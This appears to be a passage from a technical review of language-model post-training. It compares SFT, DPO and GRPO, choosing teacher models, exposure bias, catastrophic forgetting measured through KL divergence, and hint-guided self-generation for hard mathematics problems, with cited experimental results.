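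A toy experiment illustrates the idea. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The rise to 81.1 also shows a risk of training on such pairs. They favoured more headings without indicating a limit, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

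Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that labels a point $x$ according to the sign of $\langle\theta, x\rangle$, and an ideal vector $\theta^*$ gives the true labels. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. Where the two teachers agree, these effects cancel. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

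$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $c$ marks the better teacher and $r$ the worse one. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. With the right amount of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

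where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine and $e$ measures how far the errors in $v$ line up with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero. Take a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The left side is then about 0.10, and with more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training for too long undoes the benefit, because the student begins to absorb the teachers' errors.

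The proof relies on the errors being unrelated. That is less safe for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

The main practical test used Tülu 3, an open chat model whose developers had published their preference data. The developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and used GPT-4o to choose the winners. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student but replaced the responses with pairs in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B the rejected one. Before this training, the student averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B's 57.5. The original data raised the student's average to 63.0, and the Qwen pairs raised it to 63.4.

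A lead of 0.4 points is best read as a tie, which is still remarkable given the difference in teachers. But the model that wrote the chosen responses matched or trailed the student only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2, so the student had a good deal to learn from it there. A cleaner test for mathematics paired Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 66.2 on GSM8K, below the student's 76.0, yet training the student to prefer Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses to the smaller model's raised the student's score to 79.8.

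The method also gives a small gain when the chosen responses come from the policy itself. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own unfiltered answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers instead lowered the average to 62.7.

The quality gap between the paired models has to be large enough, but their quality relative to the student also matters. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen model was far below the student. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the student worse than before training. Both responses in those pairs were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability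 of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

Neither set of experiments tested whether pairs written by two weak reasoning models can improve a stronger one. The weak pairs were used to train ordinary chat models, and although Olmo's pairs contained long reasoning traces, their chosen responses came from a model much stronger than the student.

### Choosing a teacher

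Teacher quality ought to matter more for SFT, since the student has only the teacher's traces to copy. This was true in the Tülu experiments, where SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and helped more as the teacher improved. The pattern does not hold for reasoning models.

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 23 points higher on Indian engineering entrance questions. When the training questions were in mathematics, QwQ-32B's students averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1's.

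Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, made the comparison broader. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the team fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces. They did not limit the traces to correct ones. Some of the results, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-3B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-14B student |
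|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |

The strongest teacher was not the best one for any of the five students. Across the eleven teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and the student's was about −0.04 for the 3-billion-parameter student, 0.05 for the 7-billion and 0.49 for the 14-billion. These correlations are imprecise because there are only eleven teachers, but they are consistent with the idea that a stronger student can benefit more from a stronger teacher.

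Yang and colleagues propose a way to pick a teacher without first training on its traces. For each token of a trace, they compute its *surprisal*, which is the student's SFT loss on that token, and its *rank* among all the tokens the student could have written. They then divide the average rank by the average surprisal and prefer traces with a low ratio. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.05, and so a surprisal of 3.0. If one is the student's second most likely token and the other its eighth, their ratios are 0.67 and 2.7. Good traces under this measure contain tokens that the student would rarely write but that rank high among its options. The measure's rank correlation with student performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value, far stronger than the correlation for the teacher's own score.

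The pattern extends to agents that work in a computer terminal. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model separately on 10,000 traces from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest teacher on the benchmarks, but its student averaged 11.9% on three agent benchmarks, while the other four students averaged between 16.5% and 18.6%. They also got better students by keeping only traces with at least five turns. A very capable agent may finish in so few steps that its traces give a student little to imitate, though the comparison of teachers doesn't isolate that cause.

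### Small students and long traces

Longer solutions are not always better training examples for the smallest models. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set came from a reasoning model that writes long traces with frequent checking, and the other from an ordinary model of the same size that writes short ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 27.0 with long traces and 34.2 with short ones. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 40.3 with long traces and 43.4 with short. Long traces gave the higher score at 7 billion, and at 32 billion they scored 73.0 against 59.3 for short ones.

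The team reports a similar effect for the size of the teacher, but the evidence is weaker. A 72-billion-parameter teacher did worse than a 3-billion-parameter one for students of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but slightly better for both 3-billion-parameter students.

Model size may matter partly because larger models tend to know more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long traces than a general model of the same size. The test conditions may also have mattered. Li and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token and cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, which could penalise a small model that has learned to write long answers.

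The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that even a small amount of long-trace data sharply degrades small students.

Guha and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student did worse when they removed long traces from its 12,000-example training set. Its average score fell from 51.4 to 42.3 when they dropped every trace over 8,192 tokens, and to 34.2 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Part of the loss comes from having fewer examples, because they did not replace the ones they dropped.

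### Is the teacher a ceiling?

The student performed worse than its teacher in all 55 pairings that Yang and colleagues tested. But five thousand traces are too few to show where imitation would level off. Guha and colleagues' students were still improving on many benchmarks at a million examples, and they leave open whether a student would eventually overtake its teacher.

Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model overtook one of its teachers, Qwen3-32B, on AIME 2025, but only after reinforcement learning. It scored 66.2 after SFT and 70.7 after DPO, almost matching the 70.9 of Qwen3-32B, which had written the chosen traces. Reinforcement learning on its own samples then raised the score to 72.5, and a longer run raised it to 78.1. On LiveCodeBench, it finished at 83.3, still behind Qwen3-32B's 90.2. The AIME result suggests that a teacher brings the policy up to roughly the teacher's level, and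 mining the policy's own samples carries it further.

### What a teacher costs

Generating a token takes computation roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters. If a policy with $N_S$ parameters has acceptance rate $p$, and a teacher with $N_T$ parameters has acceptance rate $q$ on the same problem, then for traces of equal length the teacher is cheaper per accepted trace when

$$p < q\,\frac{N_S}{N_T}.$$

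A 7-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter teacher that succeeds 80% of the time use the same compute per accepted trace when the policy's success rate $p$ is 0.175. At $p = 0.01$, mining the policy's own samples takes 17.5 times as much compute per accepted trace as using the teacher. On problems where $p$ is above 0.175, the policy's own samples take less compute.

Developers can also reuse a teacher's traces, whereas traces mined from the policy's own samples become outdated as the policy changes. For example, Ettinger and colleagues reused about 750,000 mathematics examples from Guha and colleagues' published dataset and regenerated only the unfinished ones.

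Judging responses can add to the cost, as with Tülu 3, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues avoided that cost by treating the larger model's response as the better one, a rule that agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. Their small models also needed only about 6% of the computation for generating responses.

A reasoning teacher is useful for SFT only if developers can see its reasoning. If its interface returns only an answer or a summary, the student has no working to copy. Guha and colleagues credit models that showed their full traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, with making this kind of training possible. The shortage of open traces also affected Olmo's preference data. The team had previously drawn responses from a varied pool of models and had a judge rank them, but too few reasoning models had visible traces, which is one reason it settled on two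 Qwen models. Developers also need permission to train on the output, and Ettinger and colleagues discarded SFT data with non-commercial or unclear licences.

Losing access to a closed model may matter less than its benchmark scores suggest. GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher in its comparison, behind four open-weight models. Guha and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7, whose reasoning they could read. Using the same 1,000 mathematics problems, they trained one student on Claude 3.7's traces and another on DeepSeek-R1's. The first scored 87.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, and the second scored 95.4%.

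## Why can a correct example that the model would never write teach it little?

A teacher's trace can be correct but so unlike the policy's own writing that training on it helps little, or improves one skill while weakening others. This distribution shift may partly explain why imitating a stronger model lowered Olmo's scores on all ten benchmarks, and why the highest-scoring of the eleven teachers that Yang and colleagues compared was not the best one for any student.

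### Errors the teacher never made

In SFT, the policy learns to predict each token of a trace from the earlier tokens, all written by the teacher. In use, the policy continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Suppose a policy trained on the Fermat solution to the remainder problem writes $7^{13} \equiv 1$ where it should have written $7^{12} \equiv 1$. The teacher never made that mistake, so no training example shows how to notice it or what to write next.

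The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, where a robot or game-playing program learns from an expert's demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. A task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert gets into, the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

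$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some step is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, it may be in situations the expert never encountered, where training gives no guarantee about its behaviour, and its loss over the remaining steps can be as high as $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

Some tasks are this sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a program must output the same binary digit a thousand times by copying the previous digit, and it miscopies 0.1% of the time. If it always sees the correct previous digit, as in training, it makes one mistake on average. If it copies its own output, a formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives about 284 mistakes on average, because a slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip reverses it.

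A better bound holds if $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

With $T = 1000$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5, whereas the first bound allows 1,000, equivalent to failing at every step. This improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake ruins the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. To train such a learner, Ross and colleagues let it act, ask the expert what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, and add the answers to the training data. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

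For a trace of 16,000 tokens, the quadratic bound allows total failure once the error rate exceeds one token in 16,000. But this is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that learning from fixed demonstrations can do much better. They analyse the same logarithmic loss that SFT uses, and assume that one set of parameters governs every step, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The gap between the learner's reward and the expert's then grows at most linearly with length. If the total reward has a fixed range, as when a checker gives a single mark for the final answer, the gap does not grow with length. Their results on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this, while those on text generation were less clear.

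Language models break some of these assumptions. A teacher that samples its tokens can write a different trace each time, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for such experts. A small student also probably cannot represent a much larger teacher. But reasoning models' traces often include a mistake and its correction, which gives the student some practice at recovering. Exposure bias is probably worst for small students that learn from polished solutions.

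### A low loss on a trace the policy still won't write

DPO has a different weakness, which is that its loss can approach zero long before the policy is likely to write the chosen trace.

Take a 400-token trace by a teacher, to which the policy gives a log-probability of −400. That corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. The rejected trace is one of the policy's own failures, and for simplicity its probability stays the same. Training raises the chosen trace's log-probability to −370, so the bracket in the DPO formula goes from 0 to 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss goes from

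$$-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69 \quad\text{to}\quad -\log\sigma(0.1 \times 30) = 0.05.$$

The teacher's trace is now about ten trillion times as probable as before, but its typical token probability has risen only from 37% to 40%. In a trace that the policy writes unaided, a typical token might have a probability of 74%, giving the whole trace a log-probability of −120. For practical purposes, the policy still never produces the teacher's trace. Training on the pair has also nearly stopped, because DPO updates shrink as the loss falls and are now about a tenth of their initial size.

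When Zhou and colleagues used expert-written solutions as the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero but accuracy improved little. This is one reason they look for positive examples that the policy is already fairly likely to write.

The pairs that improved Olmo were also off-policy, but two models from the same family wrote the chosen and rejected traces, so the two sides probably differed less in style than when a teacher writes one side and the policy writes the other. In that case, DPO can lower its loss simply by favouring the teacher's phrasing.

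Adding an SFT term, as Pang and colleagues did, maintains the training signal. The SFT loss on the trace above is still 0.93 per token when the DPO loss has dropped to 0.05. SFT continues to raise the trace's probability until the policy is likely to write it, which can change the policy a great deal.

### The smallest possible change

How much does the policy have to change to give only correct answers? Let $p$ be its distribution over responses to one prompt, $S$ the set of responses that the verifier accepts, and $a$ the acceptance rate. If we sample from the policy and keep only accepted responses, we get the filtered distribution $p_S(y) = p(y)/a$ for $y$ in $S$, and zero elsewhere. Now take any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted responses, such as a teacher's checked solutions. Since $p(y) = a\,p_S(y)$ for every $y$ in $S$,

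$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_{y \in S} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{a\,p_S(y)} = -\log a + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_S).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = p_S$. The policy's own accepted samples are therefore the closest possible target, at a distance of $-\log a$. Any other source of correct answers is farther away by the size of the last term. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this in *RL's Razor* as part of their explanation of why reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does.

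In the remainder problem, the acceptance rate is 0.25, so the first term is 1.39. Suppose half of the stronger model's correct solutions cite Fermat's theorem but only 10% of the policy's do. If we count only this choice of method, the second term is 0.51, as in the earlier KL example.

Real traces also differ in wording, which can add far more to the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives its own correct traces an average log-probability of −120 and the policy gives them −400. The KL divergence is then 280. Even if the policy solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the first term is 9.2. The remaining 271 or so comes from differences between the teacher's correct traces and the policy's, and much of that may be phrasing that doesn't affect the answer.

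Shenfeld and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Each update in effect filters the policy's samples and moves the policy towards the filtered distribution. Under certain conditions, repeating these updates leads to the policy closest to the starting point that always succeeds. The proof applies only if the set of possible policies has a particular mathematical structure, which neural networks generally lack.

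The closest target may not be the most useful one. It has the same proportion of lucky guesses as the policy's accepted samples, and it uses Fermat's theorem only as often as the policy already does. When the acceptance rate is 0.9, the distance is 0.11 and there is little left to learn. SFT on *unfiltered* samples from the current policy produces an average update of zero, so the policy learns from its own correct samples only because the wrong ones have been removed.

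### Forgetting

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. To compare training methods fairly, researchers have to measure forgetting at equal gains on the new task, because a method that taught the model nothing would cause no forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with varied settings. They trained some with GRPO, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and others with SFT, using correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. They then compared each method's best results at every level of new-task accuracy. GRPO left the average on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it. The decline was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small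 gains came with a large drop in the average.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own samples and learns from failures, so the team tested the effect of each difference separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the policy's own correct samples, redrawn throughout training, caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad responses written by other models caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. Whether the data came from the policy itself mattered more than whether the training used negative examples.

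*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on different tasks when it compared GRPO with SFT on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
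|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

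Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own correct samples, drawn once before training. By the KL result above, this is the closest possible target, yet the models forgot a lot. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's responses and 0.3 with GRPO. When they drew new samples at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models were about as accurate as with SFT on the larger model's responses, and forgot little or nothing.

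A likely explanation is that the KL result concerns the whole filtered distribution, whereas this training used at most five samples per problem. Repeated passes over those samples make them much more probable than they are in the filtered distribution. The measured distances fit this explanation. After training on instruction following, the 1-billion-parameter model's KL from its starting point was 52.4 with its own fixed samples, 61.1 with the larger model's responses and 2.6 with GRPO. A mining loop therefore loses much of its protection against forgetting if it reuses old samples for too long.

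Guided self-generation can have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a copy of the model as a teacher and gave that copy extra information. SFT on the copy's successful programs led to more forgetting and lower accuracy on the programming benchmark used for training than having the copy grade traces that the model wrote unaided.

### Does better tuning remove the difference?

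Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen settings. Llama-3.1-8B had shown its largest losses when trained on general knowledge. When they reran that case with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain with almost no loss elsewhere. For tool use, similar changes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the new task by about 1 point and preserved 9.3 points on older tasks.

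Joshi and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, with a demonstration as the privileged information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had reported that this gave higher accuracy and much less forgetting than SFT on the same demonstrations. When Joshi and colleagues chose each method's settings for both gain and retention, the advantage mostly disappeared on two of three tasks. In chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The advantage remained on bar-exam questions, where SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With the loss limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5.

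So tuning matters a great deal, but it hasn't settled the question for reasoning models. None of the three main tasks in this study involved long mathematical traces, where *RL's Razor* found the steepest losses. *RL's Razor* also varied learning rates and batch sizes, but its experiments on language models tried no learning rate below 0.00001. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate for SFT on a model's own samples. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task.

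On-policy training doesn't guarantee retention either. *iSDFT* (2026) cites experiments in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting.

### Is KL the cause?

*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. The best evidence comes from a small image network trained both to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing. The team then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so each image had several correct labels. The loss of accuracy on clothing followed the same curve against KL whichever training method the team used, and KL explained 96% of the variation. SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

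The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker in language models. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the same team's language experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and some of their models forgot more than others despite a smaller KL. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation used only six models. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL. They tested one 3-billion-parameter model and started the reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so this is not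 a clean comparison of the two methods. KL is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor predictor of how much a particular model will forget.

Simplified models suggest why SFT might erase old skills. They treat the policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, because nothing in the data rewards keeping it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an objective that stands in for reinforcement learning shifted the new curve towards its target and left the old one largely in place. But the policy also began to forget under this objective when the target was far from anything it produced at the start. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the proof compares SFT with an objective whose target includes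 the old behaviour, so part of the difference comes from the choice of target.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to individual tokens. SFT data contain many tokens that contradict the policy's confident predictions, whereas the policy's own samples contain few. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. In the remainder problem, the word "Fermat" would be such a token if the policy gave a 98% probability to beginning the solution with a list. But the tokens that cause the most forgetting may sometimes also teach the most. "Fermat" introduces the new method, and it could even score well on Yang and colleagues' measure of good teaching traces, which favours tokens that are improbable but rank high among the policy's options.

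### When is a large shift worth it?

Large-scale SFT on teachers' traces works, as Guha and colleagues showed with 1.2 million examples. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a single pass of SFT on reasoning traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 44.3% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 42.2% on a programming benchmark, but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate five times lower, the model did worse on both AIME (28.7%) and instruction following (40.5%), so the lower rates that helped Joshi and colleagues do not help every training run. Models can also learn more from SFT than from reinforcement learning, as both models in the table above did for instruction following.

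More data probably helps make up for the distance between teacher and student. Song and Zheng describe pretraining experiments in which, with the student and amount of data fixed, improving the teacher helped up to a point and then made the student worse. Training the student on more data changed which teacher was best. A few thousand traces may disrupt a model's habits without replacing them with better ones, while a million can teach it new ones.

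The shift is unavoidable when the policy's correct samples lack the method it needs. A policy that solves the original remainder problem a quarter of the time by listing remainders can become reliable by training on its own successes. Listing fails if the problem asks for the remainder when $7^{p+3}$ is divided by a hundred-digit prime $p$, because no model can write out a list that long. Fermat's little theorem gives $7^{p-1} \equiv 1 \pmod p$, so the answer is $7^4 = 2401$. A policy that almost never uses the theorem will almost never solve this problem, and training it to succeed must move it far from its current distribution.

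Even then, only the missing mathematical step has to come from outside the model. Training on a teacher's full trace also pulls the policy towards the teacher's vocabulary, layout and length. A hint that names the theorem can supply the step while the policy writes the rest in its own words.

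## What can be done when the model almost never finds a right answer?

A policy that almost never solves a problem may solve it often with help. In guided self-generation, that help can be the final answer, a hint about the method, or the opening of a solution. If the problem asks for the remainder when $7^{p+3}$ is divided by a hundred-digit prime $p$, the policy might be given "the answer is 2401", "use Fermat's little theorem", or a first line showing that $7^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1. Zelikman and colleagues supplied the answer in STaR, and Zhou and colleagues later did the same for DPO and GRPO. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had the policy turn a reference solution into hints for itself. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) supplied the opening of a human-written solution.

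### Explaining a known answer

Zelikman and colleagues called their use of the answer *rationalisation*. Zhou and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method and proposed two criteria for what makes such text a good training example. They split a response into its working $c$ and its answer $a$, and write $a^*$ for the correct answer.

The first is that the example should be likely under the current policy. The second is that its working should make the correct answer more likely. Working $c_1$ is better than $c_2$ in this sense if

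$$\pi(a^* \mid x, c_1) > \pi(a^* \mid x, c_2).$$

Both criteria compare candidates with each other and set no minimum score. An expert's solution usually does well on the second criterion and badly on the first, while the policy's own failed attempt does the reverse. An explanation that the policy writes when given the answer falls between the two on both criteria.

The second criterion follows from the definition of accuracy. The policy's chance of a correct answer is $\sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, c)$, so moving probability from $c_2$ to $c_1$ raises that chance. The criterion can also rank two traces that both end in a wrong answer.

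The first criterion rests on a gradient argument. Let $J$ be the policy's accuracy on one problem, and let $s(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a correct trace $y$ changes accuracy by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\Big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|s(y)\|^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \pi(y' \mid x)\, s(y') \cdot s(y)\Big],$$

where the sum covers the other correct traces. The first term is the effect on the example itself, and it shrinks in proportion to the example's probability. If the sum is negligible, a step on a rare example achieves almost nothing.

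To argue that the sum is negligible, Zhou and colleagues assume a finite list of possible traces, each with its own score, and suppose that the gradients of these scores are all perpendicular and equally long. That is a strong assumption, and it still doesn't give the result. Under it, each product $s(y') \cdot s(y)$ equals a constant times

$$\sum_l \pi_l^2 - \pi(y \mid x) - \pi(y' \mid x),$$

which need not approach zero as $y$ becomes rare. If the policy gives one wrong trace a probability of 0.7, another correct trace 0.1, and spreads the rest thinly, the expression approaches 0.4.

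The argument is also weak for long traces. In the previous section's example, a trace that the policy writes unaided had a log-probability of −120. The first term is effectively zero at that probability too, even though the trace is typical of the policy. So nearly all the benefit of training on any long trace must come from its effect on similar traces, and the assumption of perpendicular gradients largely rules that effect out. The case for training on likely examples therefore has to rest on experiments.

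A second proof shows that explanations meet the second criterion on average, provided the policy uses the answer exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a fifth of the policy's workings are sound and lead to the correct answer 90% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. Without seeing the answer, the policy is right 22% of the time. Conditioning on the correct answer raises the share of sound workings from 20% to 82%, which raises the average chance that a working leads to the correct answer from 22% to 75%.

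A language model that is given the answer is only continuing a longer prompt, and it need not follow Bayes' rule. If it did, its explanations would have the same distribution as the workings in its own accepted samples, including those that reached the answer by a lucky guess, but it would avoid the failed draws that mining requires.

### What the explanations achieved

In the DPO version, the chosen response is an explanation and the rejected one is an attempt made without the answer. The policy either writes all its explanations before training starts (offline) or rewrites them at intervals as it changes (online). In the GRPO version, Zhou and colleagues add an SFT term to the usual objective,

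$$\lambda \log \pi(\tilde{c}, a^* \mid x),$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the explanation. A group in which every attempt fails then still produces a gradient. They set $\lambda$ to 0.04. A value of 0.5 lowered accuracy, which they attribute to leaning too heavily on imperfect explanations.

With DPO, explanations beat expert solutions as the chosen response in seven of eight comparisons, by 7 to 11 points of pass@4. The exception was online training of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, where expert solutions reached 53.6% and explanations 50.2%. The paper still calls the advantage of explanations consistent.

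The GRPO results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct differ most on the hardest problems. MATH grades its problems from level 1 to level 5:

| Training | Attempts per problem | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the policy's explanations | 4 | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| Plain GRPO | 4 | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| None | 128 | 80% | 42% | 9% |

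At level 5, the model trained with explanations solved more problems with four attempts at each than the starting model did with 128. That is hard to explain if training only made the model more likely to produce right answers it could already find.

But the plain GRPO baseline looks weak. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.4% on MATH after GRPO, apparently counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, Liao and colleagues measured 44.7% for the same model before training and 52.1% after GRPO. Differences in prompts, length limits or answer checking could account for this, but the reported margin over plain GRPO is probably overstated. The comparison with expert solutions is more informative. It showed an advantage across all levels of 6.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter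 one.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens each. For each problem, they cut a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the model reached the correct answer at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

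During training, half the prompts gave only the problem. The other half also included the partial solution, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stopped. GRPO then updated the policy on the text the model had generated, never using the human-written text as a training target.

The scores below are percentages. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while those from AIME and HMMT, a harder school competition, are new.

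| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| GRPO with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on openings and the model's successful continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

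Although the human solutions worked as guidance, SFT on them lowered the model's AIME score by 14 points. Pairing the openings of those solutions with the model's own continuations did less damage, but reinforcement learning from that starting point solved hardly any more of the hard problems than plain GRPO did.

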